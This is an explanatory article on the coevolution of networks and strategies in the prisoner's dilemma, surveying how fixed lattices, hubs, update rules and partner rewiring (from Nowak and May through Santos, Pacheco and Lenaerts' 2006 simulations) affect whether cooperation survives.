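# Coevolution of networks and strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, and how choosing partners sustains cooperation

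## Cooperation on fixed networks, and the limit it runs into

The coevolution of networks and strategies is a branch of evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads when individuals inherit or copy successful behaviour. In its models, each player in a network plays a game with the players it is linked to. The game is usually the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each does better still by cheating. Players occasionally copy a more successful partner, or replace a partner who treats them badly, so the network changes along with the behaviour. Biologists, economists and physicists use these models to ask how cooperation can last among individuals who follow only their own interest.

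Models that let players change partners came later. Most earlier work kept the network fixed and showed that a fixed network can protect cooperators, but mainly when each cooperator has few partners, and people tend to have many.

### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player receives T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. Each table below gives the payoff to the player whose choice is listed on the left.

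| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S |
| Defect | T | P |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, since T > R and P > S. But two defectors get P each, which is less than the R they would each get if both cooperated.

In the donation game, a simple case of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. A defector incurs no cost and gives no benefit.

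| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

Many simulations use a still simpler game, the weak prisoner's dilemma, which leaves only the temptation T to vary, between 1 and 2.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | T | 0 |

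In the weak version, S equals P, so a player who meets a defector gets nothing whether they cooperate or defect. The weak version therefore penalizes cooperators less than the donation game does, which matters when judging its results.

Suppose that everyone meets everyone, and that a fraction x of the population cooperates. Cooperators earn xR + (1 − x)S per encounter on average, and defectors earn xT + (1 − x)P. Defectors therefore earn x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S) more, which is positive for every x. In the donation game, this difference is always c. If strategies grow in proportion to how far their payoffs exceed the average, as the standard replicator equation assumes, then x changes at the rate −c·x(1 − x) in the donation game. It falls until no cooperators remain and everyone earns 0, instead of the b − c each would earn if everyone cooperated. As Ohtsuki and Nowak point out in *The Replicator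 Equation on Graphs*, a population made up entirely of cooperators is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because a few defectors are enough to end it.

### Networks and copying

On a network, each player occupies a node and plays only the partners it is linked to. A player's degree is its number of partners, and z is the average degree over the population. If everyone plays everyone else, the network is complete. In this section's models, the links never change. Each player either cooperates with all its partners (a cooperator) or defects against all of them (a defector), and its payoff is the sum of what it earns from these games.

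Then someone updates. Under the Fermi rule, named after a function from statistical physics, a player picks one partner at random, compares totals, and copies that partner's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(partner's payoff − own payoff)]).

The parameter β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the player copies its partner with probability 1/2, regardless of what either earned. At large β it almost always copies a partner who earned more and almost never copies one who earned less.

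In a game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, suppose a cooperator is linked to a defector and each has 30 partners, half of them cooperators. The cooperator earns 15 × 1 + 15 × (−1) = 0, and the defector earns 15 × 2 + 15 × 0 = 30. If the cooperator compares payoffs at β = 0.005, the exponent is 0.005 × 30 = 0.15, and it turns defector with probability about 0.54. If the defector makes the comparison instead, it turns cooperator with probability about 0.46. The 30-point gap favours defection only slightly, but it does so in every such comparison, and over many updates the cooperators disappear. (At β = 0.1 the same gap would make the cooperator switch with probability about 0.95.) Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, treat this game as the hardest case for cooperation. When they kept the links fixed in a 1,000-player network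 with z = 30, the outcome matched the prediction for a population in which everyone meets everyone.

### Clusters on a lattice

Martin Nowak and Robert May gave the first famous demonstration that network structure can help cooperation survive. In 1992 they put the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, where each player plays only its neighbours. Every player copied the highest earner in its neighbourhood unless it was already earning at least as much. Cooperators survived in clusters. *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009) explains that cooperators inside a cluster earned more than the defectors along its edge.

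Suppose each player has eight neighbours, and a 3 × 3 block of cooperators is surrounded by defectors. The cooperator in the middle has eight cooperating partners and earns 8. A defector just outside the block touches at most three cooperators, so it earns at most 3T. Every other cooperator in the block has the middle player as a neighbour, so none of them switches as long as 3T is less than 8. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) reports more generally that no defector can invade a rectangle of cooperators at least three players wide and three long, even with T between 5/3 and 8/3, which extends well beyond the usual range of the weak game.

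Whether cooperators can also advance depends on the shape of the border. Along a straight edge, a cooperator earns 5 and the defector facing it earns 3T, so the defector switches if T is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors, however, touches five cooperators and earns 5T. When T is above 8/5, this exceeds even the 8 that a cooperator earns when all its neighbors cooperate. Between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators therefore advance along straight edges while defectors advance at corners. Nowak and May also studied a variant in which each player plays against itself as well as its neighbors, and Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, give the corresponding range for it as 9/5 to 2.

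These results depend heavily on the copying rule. Szabó and Tőke replaced copy-the-best with the Fermi rule, whose random errors broke up the straight borders along which cooperators had been advancing. With eight neighbours and self-play, cooperators died out before T reached 1.4 at β = 2, 10 and 50. Without self-play, they survive over an even smaller range of T. Szabó and Fáth report in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that cooperators on a lattice with four neighbours last only up to T ≈ 1.07, even at the most favourable β, about 2.5. This threshold falls to 1 as β goes to zero or infinity.

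Triangles in a network help cooperation survive. Szabó and Fáth describe networks in which each player has four partners and neighbouring triangles share a single corner. Three cooperators in a triangle earn 2 each, and a defector attached to one of them earns T, so the defector tends to become a cooperator. The cooperator it copied then has three cooperating partners and earns 3, while the remaining defector in their shared triangle earns 2T. If T is below 3/2, that defector tends to convert too, and the cooperators hold a second triangle. Cooperation survives on networks like this even when players hardly ever copy a worse earner, but under that condition it does not survive on the square lattice, which has no triangles.

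*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) surveyed the whole range of T and S and found that, in the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of a lattice practically disappears under any update rule other than copy-the-best. Clustering does support cooperation, but it explains only a narrow range of cases.

### Hubs

Everyone on a lattice has the same number of partners, but in real networks the number varies. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco studied the weak prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, in which most players have few partners and a small number, the hubs, have very many. Cooperation stayed high over the whole range of T in networks where players had only four partners on average.

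Szabó and Fáth illustrate the reason with two hubs, one a cooperator and one a defector, linked to each other and each to 49 lesser players. Half of those lesser players cooperate at the start, and T = 1.5. The defecting hub begins ahead, with roughly 38 points to the cooperating hub's 25. But the lesser players earn little and tend to copy their hub, so the cooperating hub's income rises as its followers become cooperators, while the defecting hub soon has no followers left to exploit. In simulations averaged over 1,000 runs, the cooperating hub overtook the defecting hub and became the more successful player to copy.

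The number of partners also matters if payoffs add up over partners. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, calculate the totals with R = 1 and P = 0. A cooperator with 100 partners, 30 of them defectors, earns 70 + 30S, which is 40 when S = −1. A defector with ten partners, all cooperators, earns 10T, which is 20 when T = 2. The cooperator therefore earns more than the defector, which cannot happen when both have ten partners and the same mix of them. In their simulations of 10,000 players, cooperation increased from the complete network to mildly unequal networks and again to scale-free ones, and was strongest where the hubs were linked to one another. However, a negative S still strongly discouraged cooperation, even where T had lost most of its effect. The weak game omits this effect because it sets S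 = 0.

A more serious problem is that unequal networks can make it harder for cooperation to get started. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, found that these networks turn the prisoner's dilemma, at the population level, into something like a coordination problem, in which a strategy spreads once it is common enough. Simulations that begin with half the population cooperating therefore don't test whether a lone cooperator can spread. Such a cooperator most likely appears on one of the many nodes with few links. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, showed that under weak selection (payoffs that barely affect who gets copied), unequal numbers of links make it harder for this newcomer to take over. On a star, where one hub holds every link, no ratio of benefit to cost gives a randomly placed cooperator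 better odds than pure chance. Fu and colleagues add that the results would change qualitatively if each player's success depended on a single interaction with a random neighbour instead of the total over all neighbours. Hubs therefore help cooperators who are already established, in models that reward having many partners.

### The rule b/c > z

Most of these results concern one kind of network and one copying rule at a time. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, offered a formula. In the donation game, selection favours cooperation if

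b/c > z.

Selection is said to favour cooperation when a single cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors has a probability above 1/N of its strategy eventually taking over the population, and a single defector placed at random among N − 1 cooperators has a probability below 1/N. Either strategy would take over with probability exactly 1/N if payoffs made no difference.

The update rule behind the formula is death-birth updating. A random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness, which is a constant plus a small contribution from the game. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes the same rule in social terms. A random individual decides to update its strategy and picks among its neighbours' strategies according to how well they are doing, regardless of its own payoff.

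The derivation compares a cooperator and a defector competing for the empty place. Each has z − 1 other neighbours. Because strategies spread locally, players tend to resemble those around them. Under weak selection, the cooperator therefore has on average exactly one more cooperator among its z − 1 other neighbours than the defector has. This extra cooperator adds b to its payoff, but it gives up c for each of its z partners. Any benefit from the empty place itself is the same for both competitors and cancels out. The cooperator is ahead by b − cz, which is positive when b/c > z.

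The formula requires weak selection. Its derivation also assumes that every player has the same degree and that the network contains no short loops, although Ohtsuki and colleagues found that it agreed well with simulations on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, though less closely where degrees were unequal. The population must also be much larger than z. For networks of equal degree, Fu and colleagues correct for finite size with b/c > z(N − 2)/(N − 2z). With 100 players, the threshold is 12.25 instead of 10 when z = 10, and 73.5 instead of 30 when z = 30. Once each player has links to half the population, no ratio is high enough.

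### Why the rule fails under pairwise copying

Death-birth updating is the condition that matters most for later work, because most models with changing partners instead use pairwise copying of the Fermi kind, in which a player compares itself with one neighbour. When a cooperator is compared with a defector it is linked to, the cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other z − 1 neighbours than the defector has. But the defector also has the cooperator itself as a partner. These advantages cancel, so both players receive the same benefits on average. Only the cooperator loses c on each of its z links, so it trails by cz whatever the size of b. The 30-point gap in the Fermi example above is this quantity, with c = 1 and z = 30.

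Ohtsuki and Nowak proved that defectors always win under pairwise copying, in the limit of weak selection on networks where every player has the same number of neighbours. Pairwise copying leads to the same equation as birth-death updating, in which a player reproduces in proportion to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Defectors also always win when everyone meets everyone. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) extended the birth-death result to every initial arrangement of the two strategies, so a good starting position does not rescue cooperators. Under strong selection defectors do not always win, as the lattice simulations with T just above 1 show.

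Small changes to the rule move the threshold. If the updating player may also keep its own strategy, with a chance that depends on its own payoff, the condition tightens to b/c > z + 2. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four versions of birth and death. Generally, cooperation has a chance only when payoffs affect the second step, the choice among neighbours, rather than the first, the choice from the whole population. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, understandably call this sensitivity "especially troubling", since no natural population alternates strictly between one birth and one death. Applying these results to people requires knowing whether someone who changes their behaviour surveys all their acquaintances or compares themselves with one, which mathematics alone can't establish.

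### Too many partners

Even if the favourable rule holds, cooperation is hard to sustain on networks with a large z. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts collected average degrees from earlier studies of real networks, which range from 2 to 170. Co-authorship networks average about 4 partners in mathematics, 9 in physics and 15 in biology, and the network of film actors averages 30. Under the rule, cooperation would require benefits more than 30 times the cost among the actors, and more than 170 times the cost at the top of the range. Everyday favours are often worth more to the receiver than they cost the giver, but seldom by factors this large.

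Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested that a person may have many contacts but only a few strong ones, so the effective number of partners could be much smaller than the number of links. This may well be true of friendships, but having fewer partners doesn't help under pairwise copying, where weak selection opposes cooperation at any number of partners.

Santos and colleagues questioned a different assumption, that links are fixed. On a static network, a cooperator stuck with a defector can respond only by defecting too. Real people can also leave. In the researchers' simulations, letting players switch partners quickly enough produced full cooperation at z = 30, with benefits only twice the cost.

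## The first models in which players change partners (2000–2007)

Before Santos and colleagues, Skyrms and Pemantle let players change partners by learning whom to visit, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (2000). In each round, each of ten players visits one other player, chosen with probability proportional to the weight it gives that player. All weights start at 1, and after a visit both players add what they earned to their weight for the other. Habits form even when every visit pays the same, because a chance visit early on makes another visit to the same player more likely.

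They focused on the Stag Hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who hunt stag together get 1 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a rabbit hunter gets 0.75 whatever its partner does. Nobody gains by cheating a stag hunter, so a stag hunter's only risk is meeting a rabbit hunter. Those visits earn the stag hunter nothing and add no weight, so stag hunters come to visit one another.

Skyrms and Pemantle then gave each player a small chance per round of switching to whichever type had done best in the previous round. Everyone ended up hunting stag in 22% of runs when that chance was 0.1, and in 71% when it was 0.01. Rabbit hunting pays better while partners are still mostly random, so slower switching gives stag hunters time to find each other before they switch to hunting rabbits. With starting weights of 1,000 instead of 1, habits formed so slowly that fewer than 1% of runs ended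 with everyone hunting stag.

In *Evolutionary games and the emergence of complex networks* (2002), Ebel and Bornholdt put the prisoner's dilemma on a changing network. Players meet each partner repeatedly and remember its last move. Occasionally a player tries a random new strategy and keeps it if its payoff rises. A player may also try a random new partner. If its average payoff rises, it keeps the new partner and drops the one it scores worst against. The process stops when no player can gain by changing its strategy or its partners. By then most players use tit for tat, cooperating first and then repeating the partner's last move.

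However, tit for tat can sustain cooperation even when players keep the same partners. In *Co-evolutionary games on networks*, Ebel and Bornholdt (2002) had already found cooperative equilibria among the same kind of players on fixed networks. Partner switching mainly changed the network, increasing the variance in the number of partners to as much as 20 times its starting value.

### Defectors in search of partners

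Martín Zimmermann, Víctor Eguíluz and Maxi San Miguel gave their players no memory, so any extra cooperation had to come from the changing links. They presented the model in several papers, including *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership* (2001) and *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks* (2004). The players start on a random network, and each time step has three stages.

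1. Every player plays all its partners and adds up its payoffs.
2. Every player copies the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its partners. A player is satisfied if none of its partners earned more than it did, and unsatisfied otherwise.
3. An unsatisfied player that has just copied a defector cuts its link to that defector with probability p, and makes a link to a player drawn at random from the whole population.

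The new partner always accepts, and the total number of links stays the same. A player that copies a defector is itself a defector by the third stage, so only links between two defectors ever break. Cooperators cannot leave anyone. (In the 2001 version an unsatisfied defector could replace any of its defecting partners, with much the same results.)

The rule at first helps defectors, who can abandon partners that yield nothing and look for someone to exploit. *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with five cooperators and one defector at T = 1.3. The defector has two cooperating partners and earns 2.6. One of these partners earns 2 and has no partner richer than the defector, so it copies the defector. It may then leave the defector and link to a cooperator. There are now two defectors,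 but the first has lost half its income. Successful defectors tend to lose their victims, who copy them and then leave.

Defectors who leave their partners also supply cooperators with links. A defector's new link to another defector may soon break, but a link to a cooperator lasts as long as either player cooperates. Links therefore shift from pairs of defectors to cooperators.

The outcome then depends on which of the two earns more. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator with 20 cooperating partners earns 20, while a defector with eight partners earns less than 16 even if all eight cooperate. If this defector links to the cooperator, it copies the cooperator's strategy because the cooperator earns more. The cooperator now has 21 cooperating partners, so the next defector to link to it is even more likely to switch to cooperation. Zimmermann and his co-authors call cooperators who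 gain partners in this way leaders.

### How much cooperation, and how often

The 2001 paper used 10,000 players, 60% of whom started as cooperators, with R = 1, S = 0 and P = 0.1. The table gives the fraction of cooperators after 300 steps, averaged over ten starting networks.

| T | z = 4, fixed links | z = 4, p = 1 | z = 8, fixed links | z = 8, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
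| 1.35 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 1.75 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 1.95 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Both columns for each z use the same copying rule, so the difference between them comes from the changing links. Once defectors can search for new partners, temptation has little effect on the level of cooperation. But when temptation is higher, defectors earn more, and the leaders need more links to stay ahead of them. With z = 8, the best-connected cooperator had about 26 partners at T = 1.15 and 72 at T = 1.95, while the best-connected defector had 11 and 14.

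A few defectors usually remain in a run that ends in cooperation. They have no links to each other, and each earns more than the cooperators it exploits. Those cooperators keep cooperating only because each also has a cooperating partner who earns more than the defector. So the richest player in a settled network is a cooperator, even though defectors earn more than cooperators on average. Most cooperators are unsatisfied, but they copy other cooperators, so their strategy doesn't change.

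Some runs end in universal defection. If the last cooperator disappears, defectors keep changing partners forever with no cooperators left to copy, and the later papers leave such runs out of their averages. This omission matters in small populations. At T = 1.6 and p = 0.01, Eguíluz and colleagues report that universal defection ended 6% of runs with 10,000 players and 80% of runs with 1,000 players. Starting with fewer cooperators also makes this outcome more likely. The high levels of cooperation therefore apply to large populations that start with many cooperators.

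### When a leader defects

A leader keeps cooperating only while it earns more than every defector linked to it, and it copies a defector that earns more. A leader with 50 cooperating partners earns 50 by cooperating. If T = 1.7, it earns 85 from the same partners in its first round as a defector. The players who used to copy its cooperation now copy its defection, and their own followers do the same one step later. The new defectors have few cooperators left to exploit, so their incomes collapse as well.

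Zimmermann and his co-authors tested this by forcing the richest cooperator in a settled network to defect, with T = 1.7 and p = 1. Cooperation fell and then swung widely before the network settled again at a high level. The surviving rich cooperators made this recovery possible. Many players had become defectors and began searching for new partners, and some of them found and copied a cooperator who was doing better. Forcing an ordinary player to defect usually caused only a brief disturbance.

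Cascades also occur without interference while the network is still forming. They are most common when temptation is high and p is around 0.05, because leaders then gain links slowly and a defector can overtake them. Random changes of strategy also cause cascades. In the 2001 simulations, cooperation survived when these changes were rare, but frequent changes made universal defection more likely, because a new leader could fall before cooperation had recovered from the loss of the last one.

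### Reasoning about profit instead of copying

In all these simulations, defectors switch to cooperation because they copy richer cooperators. Biely, Dragosits and Thurner removed the copying in *Prisoner's dilemma on co-evolving networks under perfect rationality*. Their 1,000 players play the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1. A player that updates assumes that its partners will repeat their last actions, works out what it would earn next round by cooperating and by defecting, and picks the better option. Whichever it picks, it can also drop several defectors, since they bring it no profit. Only a player that chooses to cooperate can add partners, which it finds among its partners' partners. The researchers justify this rule by arguing that people ask a common acquaintance about a newcomer and turn away known defectors.

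The prospect of new partners is therefore the only reason to cooperate. In the main simulations a player can add up to six links per step, each worth at most b − c = 3, so cooperating can add at most 18 to the player's payoff. Defecting saves the cost of 1 on every existing link. Once a player has more than 18 partners, all of them cooperators, defecting always looks better. It often looks better sooner, because the expected gain from new links is usually less than 18.

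Cooperation therefore rises and falls. Players with few links cooperate to gain more links, then defect when they have enough, and their partners cut them off until cooperating benefits them again. When everyone updated at once, the average number of links swung between about 4 and 13. When each player updated with probability 0.6 per step, the swings were much smaller and about 75% of players cooperated, close to the best result. Players who updated less often could better predict what their partners would do, but when the probability was below 0.6 they took too long to drop defectors.

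The players that Biely and colleagues call perfectly rational look only one round ahead and don't foresee that their partners will leave. Still, the model shows that partner choice can support cooperation without imitation, provided that defectors gain nothing from each other. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that defectors kept their links to one another, cooperation collapsed.

### Costly ties and few shared friends

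In *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks* by Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues (2007), players again copy the best earner, but the number of links can vary. Each link has an upkeep cost, and in most of their simulations each additional link costs a player more than the last. Either partner can end a link if its cost exceeds what that partner earns from it. Both players must agree to a new link. A player looks for new partners either among its partners' partners, whose last action it can learn, or among strangers, whom it judges by past experience.

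The researchers ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of settings. Cooperation averaged 37% when ties had a high cost and 19% when they had a low cost. In the high-cost runs, having players always rather than never choose friends of friends as partners reduced the fraction of cooperators by about 0.11, roughly as much as raising T by 0.13. The effect isn't large, but it goes against the usual expectation that tight circles of friends protect cooperation, as triangles do on some fixed networks.

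The explanation starts with a lone defector that forms a link to a cooperator with three other partners, all cooperators. Suppose that T = 1.4, R = 1 and S = 0, and that 0.05k² is subtracted from the payoff of a player with k partners, as in some of the simulations. The cooperator earns 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and the defector earns 1.4 − 0.05 = 1.35. The defector compares itself only with this cooperator, which earns more, so it becomes a cooperator too. If the defector were also linked to the cooperator's three other partners, it would earn 4 × 1.4 − 0.8 = 4.8, more than anyone around it, and its partners would start copying it instead.

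Cooperators need protection from defectors, but they also need contact with them to convert them. On a fixed network, clustering provides the protection. In the model of Hanaki and colleagues, players can already protect themselves by cutting links, so clustering adds little and makes it harder to convert defectors. Information about newcomers also makes conversion harder, because cooperators refuse links with anyone they know defected last time, and those defectors never meet a successful cooperator to copy. Meeting partners through friends therefore harms cooperation, and Hanaki and colleagues attribute about two fifths of the harm to this information and three fifths to the clustering itself.

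Expensive ties help cooperation for a related reason. Players in the model occasionally make mistakes, and a cooperator with many partners who defects by mistake earns a lot before they can all leave, so some of them copy the defection first. When ties are expensive, players have few partners, and those partners have few links to each other, so cutting a few ties isolates the defector. More cooperation doesn't necessarily make the players better off, however, because maintaining ties can cost more than the extra cooperation earns them.

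Clustering did not have this effect in the model with leaders. When Zimmermann and his co-authors let players find 1% of new partners among their partners' partners, clustering increased a hundredfold, but most of the results stayed qualitatively the same. Whether shared friends harm cooperation therefore seems to depend on things like who may cut a link and what players know about each other.

### What remained unclear

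Apart from Biely and colleagues, the researchers who studied players without memory had them copy the best earner, the rule that favours cooperators most on a lattice. Zimmermann and his co-authors also used the weak prisoner's dilemma or something close to it. *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (2008) notes that they had explored only a small range of payoffs. Their simulations show that changing partners helps cooperators under those conditions, but they don't show whether it can keep cooperators from dying out under pairwise copying, with a real penalty for being exploited and 30 partners each.

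The models also differ in how much the speed of partner changes matters. In Skyrms and Pemantle's model, it determined which outcome was more likely. Ebel and Bornholdt varied the chance of a partner change from 0.001 to 1 per cycle and found that the value was not critical. In the leader model, the rewiring probability p mostly affected how long the network took to settle, about 1,000 steps at p = 0.01 and ten at p = 1, although slow rewiring also left more room for cascades. Hanaki and colleagues varied the ratio of partner updates to strategy updates from 0.01 to 100 and found that more frequent partner updates went with more cooperation. They used a linear estimate to put the increase over that range at about 0.22, but warn that the model is not linear and that such estimates are only a rough guide.

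Part of the disagreement comes from what each group could vary. The leader model cannot go beyond p = 1, where links and strategies change at the same rate, so it leaves out networks that change faster than behaviour. Hanaki and colleagues included such networks, but they varied speed together with temptation, tie costs and trust, and reported an average trend. Neither approach shows how fast the network must change for defectors to stop winning at a given temptation and number of partners. Santos and colleagues set out to measure this in 2006 with the time-scale ratio W.

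## The 2006 simulations of how fast players must rewire

In Santos and colleagues' model, links can change much faster or much more slowly than behaviour. Each run is a long series of events, each of which is either a strategy update, in which one player may copy a partner, or a rewiring event, in which two linked players may part. W is the rate of rewiring events divided by the rate of strategy updates, so the next event is a strategy update with probability 1/(1 + W). At W = 0 the links never change. At W = 4, four events in five are rewiring events, though some leave the link unchanged.

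### The rules

Strategy updates follow the Fermi rule. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, restate the steps of a rewiring event:

1. The simulation picks one link at random from the whole network.
2. Each of the two players is satisfied if the other cooperates and dissatisfied if the other defects, whatever its own strategy.
3. If both cooperate, nothing happens.
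4. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to keep the link. The cooperator gets its way with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β(cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff)]). It then drops the defector and links to one of the defector's other partners, chosen at random.
5. If both defect, both want to leave. The same formula decides which of them keeps its end of the link, and the winner moves the other end to a random partner of the loser.

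A player with only one link cannot lose it.

The richer player is more likely to win these contests. The cooperator in the earlier example, who earns 0 and is linked to a defector who earns 30, escapes with probability 0.46 at β = 0.005 and 0.05 at β = 0.1.

A player replaces a partner with one of that partner's own partners, because players know only the people around them and people often meet through acquaintances. Santos and colleagues add that a defector's partners are a reasonable place to look for cooperators, since the defector has been looking for cooperators too. With b = 2 and c = 1, replacing a defecting partner with a cooperating one raises a player's payoff by 2, whether the player cooperates or defects. But the player cannot check in advance whether the new partner cooperates, and the new partner cannot refuse the link.

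Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in *Coevolutionary games*, warn that a rule for changing partners can easily build in the result by treating cooperators as better at choosing partners than defectors. The 2006 rule mostly avoids this, because both types look for cooperators and compete by the same formula. Even so, cooperators can gain links through rewiring but never lose any. When a cooperator leaves a defector, the defector loses a link, and when two defectors part, one of them does.

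### The threshold

Each run began with 1,000 players on a random network in which everyone had the same number of partners (10, 20, 30 or 40). Half the players, chosen at random, started as cooperators. The researchers set β = 0.005, R = 1 and P = 0, varied T and S, and ran each setting 100 times. A run stopped once everyone had the same strategy. If that had not happened after 100 million generations, they recorded the average fraction of cooperators over the last 1,000 generations.

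As W increased, cooperators won in more games, starting with those where T was low and S was close to zero. The hardest prisoner's dilemma in the simulations had T = 2 and S = −1, which is the donation game with b/c = 2. At z = 30, cooperators took over even in that game once W exceeded about 4. On a fixed network, the rule b/c > z would require a ratio above 30.

The two results are hard to compare directly because they assume different update rules and starting populations. The fixed-network rule assumes death-birth updating, whereas the simulations used pairwise copying, which is less favourable to cooperation, so in this respect rewiring achieved more than the comparison suggests. But the rule concerns a single cooperator among defectors, and the simulations started with 500 cooperators. They show that rewiring lets an established group of cooperators beat an equal number of defectors,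 but not how such a group would form.

At the threshold, W = 4, players have many partners but review each one fairly infrequently. A network of 1,000 players with 30 partners each has 15,000 links. During 1,000 strategy updates, or one per player on average, there are 4,000 rewiring events. Any given link therefore comes up for review about once for every four times that a player considers changing its behaviour.

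Researchers disagree about whether thresholds like this are general, both in models and in experiments with people. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022), in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, suspect that many of them result from stopping too early. In one of their models, 20 players link to cooperators, drop defectors, and copy partners who earn more. From most starting networks, defection took over when the ratio of time scales was below about 10, and some cooperation remained when the ratio was higher. But at high ratios the players had few chances to copy anyone before the simulation ended, so defection did not have time to spread. They argue that the threshold would disappear with unlimited time.

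This explanation doesn't fit the 2006 result well. Santos and colleagues ran their simulations until one strategy had taken over or an enormous number of generations had passed, and above the critical W cooperators had replaced the defectors rather than just surviving until the run ended. Bara and colleagues' more general point, that the effect of speed depends on the rules, does apply. Perc and Szolnoki describe a 2009 model by Fu, Wu and Wang in which only cooperators can leave defectors, and the cooperators who leave can find new partners anywhere in the population. Cooperation did best at an intermediate speed instead of above a threshold, and the network tended to split into separate communities of cooperators and defectors. Very fast switching may have stopped helping because defectors cut off from cooperators had none to copy.

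### What moves the threshold

The critical W rises with the number of partners, z, which Santos and colleagues attribute to the larger number of links that need rewiring. On average, each link comes up for review 2W/z times for every strategy update per player. At W = 4, that is 0.8 times with 10 partners each and 0.2 times with 40. If the number of partners doubles, W must also double for each link to be reviewed as often.

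Raising z also makes selection stronger, because a defector with z partners earns c × z more than a cooperator with the same number and mix of partners. With c = 1 and β = 0.005, a cooperator comparing itself with that defector switches to defection with probability 0.51 if z = 10 and 0.55 if z = 40. Some of the increase in the critical W could therefore come from the larger payoff gap.

In the simulations, a smaller β lowered the critical W. When payoffs matter less, cooperators who earn less than their defecting partners last longer, which gives rewiring more time to bring cooperators together.

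They also varied β separately for copying and for rewiring, with W fixed at 2 and z at 30. They kept S = 1 − T, which makes each game a donation game with b = T and c = T − 1. The ratio b/c falls from infinity at T = 1 to 3 at T = 1.5 and 2 at T = 2. In every case, everyone ended up cooperating below a critical temptation and defecting above it. Weaker selection on copying raised this critical temptation and made the change more gradual. Weaker selection on rewiring did the same, presumably because cooperators usually earn less than the defectors they are trying to leave, and a low β gives them a nearly even chance of getting away. The effect of each β depends on the value of the other.

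### How cooperators overtake defectors

Copying produces clusters of cooperators, as it does on fixed networks, but with 30 partners each, the clusters alone cannot sustain cooperation. Rewiring then reduces the number of links between cooperators and defectors. When a cooperator leaves a defector, the defector immediately loses the 2 points it earned from that link. The cooperator stops losing 1 point and gains 1 if its new partner cooperates. If the new partner defects, the cooperator is no worse off and can try again. Defectors keep looking for cooperators, which creates new mixed links, but these are temporary because the cooperator may leave or one of the two may copy the other. A link between two cooperators lasts as long as both keep cooperating, so such links accumulate.

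Cooperators also gain partners. When a player drops a link to a defector, the link moves to one of the defector's neighbours, and players with many partners receive more of these links because they are neighbours of more people. As their partners copy them, cooperators become hubs with the same advantages as on a fixed network. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (2017) describes the same sequence in a related model, in which cooperators first gain partners and then spread, provided copying is slow enough.

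To help separate these effects, Van Segbroeck and colleagues made cooperators and defectors differ in their willingness to compete over a link, with W = 2.5 and z = 30. When defectors never competed, cooperators could leave them at will, and cooperation survived at higher temptations than when both types competed. When cooperators never competed, they could not leave defectors at all, and cooperation did worse than when both types competed but better than on a fixed network. In that case only links between two defectors could still move, as in the earlier model of Zimmermann and colleagues. Van Segbroeck and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to the unequal numbers of partners that the defectors' search produces. Escaping from defectors therefore accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

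### Why inequality is greatest at the threshold

Every player starts with the same number of partners, and any rewiring makes the numbers unequal. Santos and colleagues measured this inequality by the variance in the number of partners and by how many partners the best-connected player had. For each z, the best-connected player's number of partners was largest when W was close to its critical value.

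When W is well below the critical value, cooperators die out before they can collect many links. Defectors keep rewiring because none of them is ever satisfied, but no player stays attractive for long, so the inequality remains modest. Near the critical value, a few cooperators survive for a long time among many defectors. They become large hubs because everyone is looking for a cooperating partner and few are available. When W is higher, cooperators never become so rare. The links that leave defectors are spread over many cooperators, and the defectors soon disappear. Everyone is then satisfied, so rewiring stops and the network keeps its shape.

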